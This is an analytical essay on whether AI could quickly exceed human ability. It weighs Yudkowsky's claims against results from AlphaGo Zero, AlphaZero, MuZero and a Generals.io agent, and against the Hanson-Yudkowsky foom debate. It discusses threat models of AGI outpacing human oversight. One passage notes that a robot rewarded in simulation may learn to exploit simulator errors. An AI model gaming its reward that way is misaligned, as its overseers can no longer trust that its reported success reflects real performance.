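# Fast AI capability gains beyond human level: the evidence from self-play, learning efficiency and the limits of inference

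## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about whether its abilities would level off near those of capable people or keep rising, and about whether any further rise would take months or decades. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat both questions as open.

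Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, was far more confident. Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, listed 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, and he opened the list with a paragraph about learning. When MIRI, as the institute is known, published an edited version of the list, it left that paragraph all but untouched. It contains four claims:

1. The Go observation: AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, passed everything that people had learned about the board game Go after a day or so of playing against itself, with no human games to study.
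2. The no-ceiling claim: "AGI will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed."
3. The evidence claim: a system much smarter than people could learn from less evidence than people need. Theory sets limits here, but very high ones.
4. The pace claim: nothing ensures, unless somebody intervenes, that events will move slowly enough for people to react easily.

Only the Go observation reports something that happened. The rest are inferences about systems that nobody had built, and Yudkowsky argues for them very briefly. He puts the Go example before the no-ceiling claim, supports the evidence claim with one parenthesis about information theory, and gives no argument in that paragraph for the pace claim. His pace claim there is only that events will not keep to a convenient speed by default, which is weaker than claiming that they will outrun people.

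### From Go to general AI

AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and the training procedure makes those that lead to higher reward more likely. In a board game, the reward is the result of the game. In self-play, the program learns by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does and it needs no human games or commentary.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave AlphaZero the rules and a network with random settings. Within 24 hours it played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. In Go it took eight hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the earlier DeepMind program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, so Yudkowsky's "day or so" if anything overstates the time. His phrase about accumulated human knowledge is less exact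 than the experiment, which measured playing strength against other programs. A program can beat everyone alive without containing everything people know about the game, but strength is enough for the use Yudkowsky makes of the example.

He directs it at someone who expects a machine to reach the human level by learning from people and then stall, because nobody better remains to learn from. That expectation has some basis, since a program that imitates recorded games has no example of play better than the best game in the record. DeepMind's original AlphaGo started from such records. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that no one had found rules of thumb that worked for Go, so the knowledge had to come from databases of games, and only later from self-play. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without the human games and ended up stronger.

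Go is a counterexample to the claim that machines must stall at the human level. But it does not establish that they will avoid stalling in medicine or engineering, and the no-ceiling claim concerns general ability, not one game. Supporting that claim requires evidence of a signal that could replace the human teacher in those other fields and still separate better work from worse when the work is already better than any person's. Examples of systems that have passed people in field after field and kept improving would also support it.

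Researchers at Google DeepMind take the claim seriously. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the company's safety strategy, includes "no human ceiling" among its five core assumptions, meaning that AI abilities will not stop advancing once they match those of the most capable people. This is a reasonable precaution for planning, not a finding. Genewein and colleagues think that developers may get past a shortage of good training data fairly smoothly by using data that AI systems generate through their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world. That would be the closest general counterpart to self-play, but whether it works as well outside games has to be tested.

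A hypothesis is a possible explanation of the data, and its probability mass is the share of total belief it holds. For example, when a lamp goes out, its owner might give half her belief to a dead bulb, 30% to a blown fuse and 20% to a power cut in the street. She then sees that the neighbours' windows are lit, which rules out the power cut. The other two hypotheses share its 20% in proportion to their existing mass, so the bulb now holds 62.5% and the fuse 37.5%. In this picture, learning from evidence means moving mass away from hypotheses that predicted badly. The information an observation provides is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. The owner already gave lit windows an 80% chance, so seeing them provides only about a third of a bit.

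In these terms, the limit in Yudkowsky's parenthesis is that a bit can remove at most half the probability mass from the hypotheses under consideration. As he says, this leaves a great deal of room above human performance. But the limit doesn't show that AI can use that room, just as the speed of light doesn't show how fast a car can go. The claim also needs evidence that a system somebody could actually build, with finite computing power and a workable list of hypotheses, would come closer to the limit than people do. The Go observation doesn't provide that evidence, as a count of AlphaZero's games shows.

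The claim about pace depends on how fast AI systems gain ability and how fast people can notice, decide and act. The paragraph in *AGI Ruin* contains no estimate of either. Even the speed of AI progress is hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues consider separately how much computing power will be available and how much ability it will produce. They estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. They get this by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5 times in hardware per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithms, which gives 11.25, and rounding down. The resulting gain in ability is much less certain. Ability would rise by one step a year if each step required ten times as much compute as the one before, but tenfold a year if it grew in proportion to compute. They think either could happen, or anything in between.

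A person can accept the no-ceiling claim and still reject sudden jumps. The 2025 strategy document assumes both "no human ceiling" and "approximate continuity", meaning that ability will not leap while computing power and research effort grow smoothly. But continuity relates ability to inputs rather than to time, so if the inputs grow tenfold every year, even smooth progress can be too fast for a legislature or a safety team. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* expects a faster change and specifies its speed, which Yudkowsky's paragraph does not. It says that an AGI capable of science and engineering would probably outperform human intelligence vastly, and "immediately (or very quickly)".

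The dispute over pace is older than AlphaZero. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether one AI project could improve its system so quickly that it outpaced the rest of the world, a scenario they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a debate they held in person in 2011. Yudkowsky's case rested on an AI that could rewrite its own design, so that each improvement would make it better at improving itself. Hanson replied that powerful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community, and that only three events in the last few million years (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) had raised growth rates suddenly and permanently, with the gains spread more evenly each time. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson gave less than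 a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave more than 10%. They returned to the question in 2017, when they argued about Go. By 2022 Yudkowsky's opening paragraph did not mention self-rewriting. AlphaZero had given him an example of a program that rapidly surpassed people without ever altering its own learning method.

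*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives some indication of how far specialists accept the four claims. It records the views of eight members of the company's alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, on the items in the list. The opening item was among those that drew the most agreement. One respondent agreed strongly and suspected that it was a major source of disagreement with the wider machine-learning community. Another agreed but rejected the implication that progress would be discontinuous. The team's short summary of the item covers the ceiling and the evidence but not the pace, although some respondents worked from the original text. The team was divided on a later item, which states that fast gains are likely and would upset several safety measures at once. One member doubted that fast gains were likely, and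 one remarked that fast need not mean discontinuous. The agreement seems to be mainly about how far AI could go, and much less about how soon.

### Calendar speed and sample efficiency

"Human learning speed" can mean calendar speed or sample efficiency, and the argument depends on which is meant. Calendar speed is how quickly a system learns in elapsed time, however much experience it uses. Sample efficiency is how little experience or data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill.

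AlphaZero learned Go in far less time than any human student could, but it used far more experience. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after eight hours and 165,000 training steps. Each step used 4,096 board positions, for a total of about 676 million, counting any repeats. That is more than twenty times the 29 million or so that a person would see by playing ten games a day for forty years, at some 200 moves a game. (Neither figure includes positions that a player only examines while choosing a move.) AlphaZero was this fast because Silver and colleagues ran 5,000 specialised chips in parallel to generate the games. A single chip would have needed about four and a half years.

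A learner can also be slow in calendar time but very sample-efficient, like a physicist who takes a year to work out a law from one page of measurements.

The difference matters because spending more money can shorten calendar time wherever experience is cheap to produce. A laboratory can get more games of Go by adding chips, but learning what a drug does to patients after five years takes five years and a supply of patients. In work of this kind, a system that needs far more experience than a person will also be slow in calendar time, whatever hardware it runs on. Only better sample efficiency, or some way of doing without the trials, would speed it up. The Go observation is therefore good evidence that machines can learn faster than humans in calendar time. But the evidence claim depends on machines beating humans in sample efficiency, and the Go observation is, if anything, evidence against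 that.

### Knowledge implied by rules and knowledge of the world

Some knowledge is implied by known rules, so a learner that has the rules can work it out by computation alone. In Go, for example, the rules determine which positions win, and a computer with enough time could find the best move without ever seeing a person play. AlphaZero used millions of self-play games to calculate what the rules already implied, with no new information from outside the game.

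Knowledge of the world requires observation. Computation alone can't determine how many people live in Lagos or whether a particular bridge has a crack in it. A system a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for the survey or the inspection, though it may make better use of the result.

Mathematics and a good part of engineering fall on the same side of this line as games, because their rules are known. In Sotala's summary of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky's examples of exact prediction are the path of the first moon rocket, which people could plot from the laws of physics before launch, and a computer chip, which engineers can check before anyone makes it. But people had obtained those laws from centuries of observation, and plotting the path also requires measured quantities such as the distance to the Moon. Most practical problems similarly combine measured facts with a long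 computation, and how far a fast thinker can get in them depends on the proportions.

Yudkowsky does not assume that self-play carries over unchanged to such problems. Later in *AGI Ruin* he writes that for a task like building nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery), a million failed training runs would be too expensive, so a system able to do it would have to generalise far beyond the situations it had trained on. His argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence claim. AlphaZero could learn a little from each of a vast number of games, but a system with only a handful of real trials would have to learn a great deal from each one, or reason its way to the answer from existing observations.

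## How programs passed human play in board games

AlphaZero's method came from AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, October 2017). AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, with no human games or advice about good moves. Its designers supplied the rules of Go, a procedure for scoring finished games and a network laid out to match the 19-by-19 board. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change its value.

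### The training loop

The program improved by repeating four steps:

1. A neural network takes a board position and gives two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.
2. A tree search uses those outputs to look ahead, and arrives at a better set of move probabilities.
3. The program picks a move from the improved probabilities, and goes on doing this for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
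4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's probabilities, and its value comes closer to the actual result. The adjusted network then guides the next round of searches.

The search in step 2 consists of 1,600 simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not evaluated before. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. On the way down, the simulation always takes the move *a* with the highest score:

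score(*a*) = Q(*a*) + C × P(*a*) × √N / (1 + N(*a*))

Q(*a*) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move *a*. P(*a*) is the probability that the network assigned to the move before any search. N(*a*) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, N is the total for all the moves in that position, and C is a constant that determines how widely the search explores.

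Q favours moves that have turned out well, and the rest of the formula favours moves that look promising but have rarely been tried. Suppose C is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. The network gave move A a probability of 50%, and the 80 simulations that tried it had an average value of 0.10. It gave move B only 5%, and the four simulations that tried B averaged 0.20. A scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, so the search tries B next. B will collect more visits if it keeps doing well, despite the low probability the network gave it, but the search will return to A if B's average falls.

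When the simulations are finished, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities. For the first 30 moves of a training game, a move that received 40% of the visits has a 40% chance of being played, which gives the program a variety of openings to learn from. After that, it plays the most visited move. The designers also mixed random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search would occasionally examine a move to which the network had given a low probability.

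Training then reduces a quantity called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs were from their targets:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(*a*) log p(*a*) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1.2)², or 1.44. In the middle term, π(*a*) is the probability the search gave move *a*, p(*a*) is the probability the network gave it, and Σ is the sum over all moves. This term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. For example, if the search split its probability 70–30 between two moves and the network split it 40–60, the term is about 0.79, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the search. In the last term, θ is the set of all the network's adjustable numbers, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c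 is a small constant (0.0001). This term slightly increases the total when those numbers are large, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

The loop depends on the search choosing better moves than the network would alone. The network assigns probabilities to moves without examining the replies. The search does examine them, and it gives a move fewer visits after finding a strong reply. It also averages many evaluations, so some of the network's errors cancel out. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the true result, which replaces the network's estimate. Even a bad network therefore gets some accurate training data about positions near the end. Once it has learned from that data, searches that start a few moves earlier become more reliable, and the improvement can spread back towards the opening.

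Search made the finished program much stronger. When Silver and colleagues had its network play the move it rated most probable, without any search, it was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, the same network was stronger than every other program in their tournament.

A person can learn in a similar way, by analysing a position for an hour and then trying to see the answer at a glance next time. In AlphaGo Zero, each improvement in the network's quick judgement also improved the next analysis, which raised the standard the network had to meet. The training loop made no use of human play, so there was no particular reason for the program's progress to stop at the human level.

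To guard against the program getting worse, the designers had the new network play 400 games against the best one so far after every 1,000 training steps. The new network took over generating training games only if it won more than 55% of those 400 games.

### The results in Go

In its main run, AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol 4-1 and had taken several months to train. After 72 hours the two programs played a match under the same time limits as the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100-0. It ran on four TPUs, Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

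Silver and colleagues then trained a second copy, with a network twice as deep, for about 40 days and 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. It also beat AlphaGo Master, a version that had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. The 100–0 score came from the first copy, which trained for three days.

The ratings are on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rank players. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

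1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. The gap between 5,185 and 3,739 is 1,446 points, which gives 99.98%. On that estimate AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,100. (The formula in the authors' manuscript has the number e where this one has 10, which would give 97.4%. But the authors also state that a 200-point gap means a 75% chance of winning, and only the version with 10 comes close to that.)

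A 100-game match could not confirm a figure like 99.98%. A score of 100–0 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the winner's chance of winning each game was above about 97%, which corresponds to a lead of about 600 rating points. The larger figure relies on a tournament among several programs and on the assumption that one number can describe a player's results against every opponent. That assumption is not entirely safe for Go programs, because researchers later found specific weaknesses in them. Self-play also tends to inflate ratings, so Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players.

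*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* also compared self-play with learning from people, using a network of the same design trained to predict the moves in a database of human games. On a separate set of professional games, this network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for the self-taught network of the three-day run. Yet the self-taught program was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. Learning from people gave stronger play at first but a weaker final program, as one would expect if imitation limits a program to roughly the quality of its examples. The self-taught network also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, so it hadn't merely learned a style that worked against copies of itself.

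AlphaGo Zero passed quickly through the range of human skill at Go, but it didn't learn skills in the same order as people. After three hours of training it concentrated on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and by 19 hours it was playing for territory and influence. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. But it learned late in training about ladders, chasing sequences that can run across the whole board and that people learn in their first lessons.

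### AlphaZero, MuZero and the "day or so"

AlphaZero applied the same loop to chess and shogi as well as Go, with almost no changes from game to game. Chess and shogi were a harder test because the network design suited Go, where the same pattern of stones means much the same anywhere on the board. Chess and shogi have pieces that move in different ways and rules that depend on the square. Shogi is also much larger than chess, with about 10^71 possible positions against 10^47, according to *Learning to Play*. AlphaGo Zero had turned each training position into eight by rotating and reflecting it. This doesn't work for chess, and AlphaZero dropped it even for Go.

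Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game. In each case 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games while 64 newer ones trained the network. The preprint of December 2017 gives these figures:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program to overtake | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Lee |
| Time to overtake it | 4 hours | under 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Length of the whole run | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
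| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Opponent in the final match | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) |
| Wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |

Critics objected to the chess match because Stockfish was a year-old version with little memory, and a fixed minute per move prevented it from saving time for difficult positions. The journal version of the paper, published in *Science* in December 2018, reported a new match that addressed these objections, with 1,000 games played under tournament conditions. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. The result was clear, but the lead amounts to only about 50 Elo points, partly because strong chess players draw so often. Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, so the chess experiment is mainly evidence of how quickly self-play can reach a level that took programmers decades to approach.

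AlphaZero's training times for Go are longer in the *Science* version than in the preprint. It took 30 hours to pass AlphaGo Lee, compared with eight in the preprint, and the whole run took 13 days, compared with 34 hours. These figures can't come from the same run, so DeepMind probably trained AlphaZero on Go again, for longer, and reported the new run in the journal.

Yudkowsky's "day or so" fits either figure. AlphaGo Zero took 36 hours to pass the same opponent, so the three runs took between a third of a day and a day and a half. These times cover only training, not the years people had spent developing the learning method. DeepMind had used a preliminary run to tune AlphaGo Zero's search, and AlphaZero reused most of those settings. DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero two years after one of its earlier programs beat the European champion in October 2015.

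AlphaZero's search needs the rules of the game to work out which position follows each move. In 2019 DeepMind published MuZero, which learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the board into an internal description. Another predicts how a move will change that description and what reward will follow, and a third gives move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The search uses these predictions instead of programmed rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it also learned Atari video games from the picture on the screen. It still had to play the real game a very large number of times to get the results it learned from.

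### How much play the programs needed

A person who played ten games a day for forty years would play 146,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, or about 34 such lifetimes, in three days. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 17 lifetimes of games when it passed AlphaGo Lee. Its forty-day run covered nearly 200 lifetimes. AlphaZero's runs in the preprint covered about 144 lifetimes for Go, 164 for shogi and 301 for chess.

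Playing many games at once made this possible. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, a single copy of AlphaGo Zero would have needed more than 12 years to play its 4.9 million games one after another. To finish in three days, DeepMind must have run the equivalent of about 1,500 games at a time. All of these games trained one network, whereas a person can't play that many serious games at once and remember the lessons of them all.

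The number of games also leaves out most of the computation. At 1,600 simulations per move, the three-day run involved roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. Human players also read ahead, but on a far smaller scale.

A single player may not be the right comparison, though. A professional learns from teachers, books and the recorded games of earlier masters as well as from her own games, while AlphaGo Zero had no such help. Silver and colleagues compare its three days of training with the Go knowledge that people built up from millions of games over thousands of years. By that standard, 4.9 million games doesn't look wasteful, and may even be fewer than people needed. Nobody knows how many games human players would need if they had to start again without that tradition, so the figure of 34 lifetimes shows how much the program played but not how efficiently it discovered good play.

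### Computing power and playing strength

A game program can use extra computing power during training or during play, and the effect during play is easier to measure. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search, so search alone added 2,130 points. In chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra time than its opponents did. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network directed the search to the most promising lines. In the tests for the *Science* version of the paper, Stockfish needed ten times as much time as AlphaZero to match it.

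The published training runs don't show a consistent gain in strength for each doubling of computation. AlphaZero's Go run in the preprint used about twice as many simulations as AlphaGo Zero's three-day run (more than four times as many games, with half as many simulations per move). It won their match 60–40, a lead of about 70 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero's forty-day run suggests a much larger gain, about 300 points per doubling. It used about 12 times as many games as the three-day run had played by the time that run drew level with AlphaGo Lee, and each evaluation took about twice as much computation because the network was twice as deep. It finished 1,446 points above that level. Training computation was not the only difference in either comparison, because AlphaZero no longer exploited the symmetry of the Go board and the forty-day program had more time per move when it was rated. Both comparisons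 still show that strength kept rising well past human level as training increased.

Better design mattered as much as more computing. Silver and colleagues trained four different networks on the same 2 million self-play games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one, the residual network, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network for both moves and values, instead of two separate ones, added about 600 more. Part of the second gain came from faster computation during play, but the better-designed networks also became far more skilled from the same games. This partly supports the idea that better design can greatly improve sample efficiency, although it compares programs only with each other, not with people.

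The hardware needed for play shrank too. AlphaGo Fan ran on 176 GPUs in 2015, AlphaGo Lee on 48 TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips) in 2016, and AlphaGo Zero on four TPUs in 2017.

### Generals.io: a week on four GPUs

By 2026 a university group could do something similar on hardware that would fit in one server. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained to play Generals.io, an online strategy game with several thousand active players. Two players start on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, each with a base, called the "general", and an army that grows as their territory grows. They move at the same time, every half second, and a player wins by capturing the other's general. Each player can see only the squares next to their own territory, so the game involves guessing and bluffing, unlike chess and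 Go.

The method is simpler than AlphaGo Zero's. The program doesn't search ahead, either in training or in play. Its network chooses each move directly. After each batch of games, training makes a move more likely if play went better than the network had predicted, and less likely if it went worse. The only reward is +1 for winning and −1 for losing. A program can therefore pass the human level through self-play without learning from a search, as long as the game has a clear result and the opponent is about equally strong.

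Training was hard to start because two players who move at random on a large map almost never capture a general, and without captures the program has nothing to learn from. Straka and colleagues began with the generals two to six squares apart. They widened the distance in stages, each time the program reached a 60% win rate against an opponent that moved at random.

Training the Generals.io agent took seven days on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, or 672 GPU-hours. AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run used about 170,000 chip-hours to generate its games. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a modern GPU does far more in an hour than a 2017 TPU, and learning Generals.io without search takes less computation. Even so, a small academic group could run the Generals.io experiment.

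The amount of experience did not fall with the cost. Each training iteration used about a million turns of play, and the version that played people came from iteration 38,000, after about 40 billion turns. At half a second a turn, that is more than 600 years of continuous play. At about 730 turns a game, it is some 55 million games, or about 375 lifetimes at ten games a day.

A fast simulator made so much play practical. The group's new version of the game ran at 42.8 million turns a second on one GPU when the moves were random, while an older simulator ran at 8,800 on a 64-thread processor. Simulating 40 billion turns takes about a quarter of an hour at the new speed and would have taken 52 days at the old one, not counting the network's computation.

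A second speedup came from leaving out the least informative positions, such as those in which one side had almost certainly won. In a separate set of 24-hour tests, runs that discarded between a quarter and three quarters of their samples finished 150 to 250 Elo points above runs that trained on everything. When Straka and colleagues compared the runs after equal amounts of play, the difference was much smaller and could have been due to chance. The program learned faster in elapsed time because it spent less time on each turn, but there was little sign that it needed fewer turns.

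They also tested a form of human advice, an extra reward for having more land and a larger army than the opponent. A program trained with this reward was about 150 points ahead after 24 hours, but only about 90 ahead after 48. The advice helped most at the beginning, as human games did in AlphaGo Zero's experiment. The final program didn't use it.

The finished program played on the public ladder for two months, from a laptop with no GPU. It chose each move in about 32 milliseconds and, like human players, was limited to one move per turn. It ranked first in all ten weekly rankings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It also beat an earlier learning program, which had started by copying expert players, by 22 games to 1. Straka and colleagues recalculated the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games played in those months, and their program came first under every method. Its lead was less certain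 under one setting that counts only a player's last ten or so games. Under that setting, they estimated a 25% chance that another player was at least as strong.

The program is better than the best people at Generals.io. Up to September 2026, its record against the two highest-rated humans was 189–67 and 32–18, which corresponds to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points. Those two players still won 26% and 36% of their games against it. The lead over the second player is uncertain because, with only 50 games, the program's true winning rate could be as low as 51%.

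## How far the game results carry beyond games

AlphaGo Zero disproved the general rule that a learner must stall near the human level once it runs out of human teachers. AlphaZero in chess and shogi and the Generals.io program are later counterexamples, but all of these are games. Whether a general system would also surpass people, and do so quickly, depends on how much other work resembles a board game. Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this as soon as the Go result came out.

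### The exchange of 2017

Within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed the result as evidence for his side of an earlier debate with Hanson, whom he had told that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap." As he remembered it, Hanson had expected any single AI project to be held back by its need for the knowledge that people accumulate in each field and for specialised components that only a large market of companies could supply. AlphaGo Zero did without both. It used none of the opening sequences and tactics that players had developed over centuries, yet it beat the versions that had started from human games, and its design was simpler than its predecessor's. Yudkowsky thought that any group unable to build one lacked either Google's chips or DeepMind's skill in using published ideas.

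The pace of progress in Go also impressed Yudkowsky. In two years, programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that humans were hardly a challenge. He had expected such jumps to come from an AI improving its own design, but this one came from people improving and simplifying the design. He admitted that he hadn't foreseen it and had lost money betting against it.

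Hanson replied that he had never denied that AI could progress quickly at a particular task. He doubted that one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he regarded AlphaGo Zero as another. But programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson expected this to be true of broad AI too. When a reader objected that he was treating the Go result as no evidence at all, he answered that the result was the difference between having N tools and N+1.

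Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not a general AI. He argued that if even general systems had to progress slowly, one field at a time, then a narrow system should not have progressed so quickly. That doesn't follow, because AlphaGo may have progressed quickly because it was narrow. The weakness of Hanson's reply is that almost any new system could count as tool N+1, so it is hard to say what would refute him. One reader suggested a test in which a long series of AI systems that became more capable without becoming more complicated would favour Yudkowsky.

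This disagreement stems from an older one about why people outdo chimpanzees. Yudkowsky credits a better brain design, while Hanson credits a one-time change that allowed people to accumulate culture. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Peter McCluskey sided with Hanson because of Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and better only at social learning. If he is right, AlphaGo Zero is a poor model of how general ability developed in people, because it did not learn from others.

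### Facts that are hard to learn from the world

Yudkowsky expected critics to object that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. He granted this, but pointed out that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn to play well. Anyone who expected the outside world to slow AI down would, he argued, have to assume all of the following:

- The world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for a system that gets through centuries of human-style study in three days.
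- People have gathered these facts over centuries, although they needed centuries to learn even Go, where no facts were missing.
- AI systems can't quickly take this knowledge over from people, although people take it over from one another.

He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and asked people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

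His comparison of centuries with three days is about knowledge that follows from known rules, so it doesn't show how fast a machine could learn facts that require observation. Another commenter under the post pointed out that most of what anyone knows about China comes from other people, and expected a general AI to depend on human testimony too.

Language models, which learn by predicting text, have since tested the last of these assumptions. In a few months of training, they absorb a large part of what people have written, so acquiring existing knowledge is mostly no longer a barrier. But they still depend on the accumulated human knowledge that Hanson said would matter. Neither the Go results nor training on existing text shows how quickly a machine would learn facts that nobody has yet recorded.

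### The two positions after language models

Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under the same post in 2020, thought that much of what Yudkowsky had said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. It had a simple, standard design but beat many specialised programs without extra training for their tasks, and it improved substantially on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger. A year later he estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of everyone else, which is a substantial lead for one company but far short of one system outpacing the rest of the world.

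*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post written after GPT-4's release, compares the predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013 with what happened. It gives Hanson a slightly better record overall. Yudkowsky was right that AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains, and that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, was a dead end. Hanson was right that AI designs would converge and that improvements would spread between projects. He also put more weight on computing power, while Yudkowsky guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind of about human intelligence.

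The post's author finds the dispute over human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero bears on, harder to settle. GPT-4 and similar models learn from a large share of everything people have written, and developers choose the mixture carefully. The paper on Google's PaLM 2 model credits 18 people for the data, more than for the design. The post also cites DeepMind's StarCraft II program, which started from human games, as a sign that richer games need human data. (It makes the same claim about OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but that program learned through self-play, with a detailed reward designed by people.) The Generals.io program weakens this argument because it surpassed people at a game with hidden information without studying any human games.

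Several commenters scored the predictions differently. One judged Yudkowsky more accurate on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson more accurate on computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. That seems about right. A single simple design worked across a very wide range of tasks, which is close to the test that Hanson's reader had proposed and counts against Hanson's expectation of complicated combinations. But the systems became broadly capable by learning from people, at great expense, and rivals could copy most of the improvements. On these points they look much more like the future Hanson described than like AlphaGo Zero. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning to language models, which could make the evidence more favourable to Yudkowsky.

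### What Go supplied

Self-play worked in Go partly because the game provides things that most work does not, most importantly exact rules, a perfect simulator, a clear winner, full information and an opponent at the right level. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and former professional card player, listed some of these advantages in a 2017 comment on Yudkowsky's post.

The rules of Go state exactly which moves are legal and what each one does, but nobody could write such rules for running a hospital ward. A program can instead learn the consequences of its actions, as MuZero did successfully for board games and Atari. However, MuZero could check its predictions against a real game that responded at once and always behaved in the same way, while a hospital would respond more slowly and much less consistently.

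Exact rules also make a perfect simulator possible, so AlphaZero could play millions of practice games in one. A robot that folds laundry has no such simulator, because programs only approximate how cloth behaves. Engineers therefore train robots in imperfect simulators and vary the friction, weight and lighting at random, so that the robots learn behaviour that works under many conditions. This method has worked quite well for walking, but it works less well when small errors in the simulator change the outcome. A robot rewarded for success in simulation may also come to rely on those errors.

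A program can work out who won a finished game of Go. Legal advice has no such clear result, or none for years. Developers of language models often use human judgement instead. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. Training then depends on human judgement again, and once answers are better than the raters can judge, the reward no longer reliably separates good answers from better ones. This is less of a problem in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check many of the answers.

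Both players in Go see the whole board, whereas a company negotiating a price doesn't know the other side's limit. Mowshowitz noted that a Go player can safely assume an expert opponent, but that this assumption is unsafe when information is hidden. In poker, a bet is worth making only if the player also makes it with other hands, since otherwise it reveals the hand. One remedy is counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, adds up how much better each alternative would have done at every decision (its regret), and chooses the alternatives with the most regret more often. If folding lost one chip and calling would have won three, the regret for not calling is four. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can exploit. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Libratus, which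 uses the method, beat top professionals at two-player poker. The guarantee doesn't extend to most negotiations, where there may be many parties and all of them can gain.

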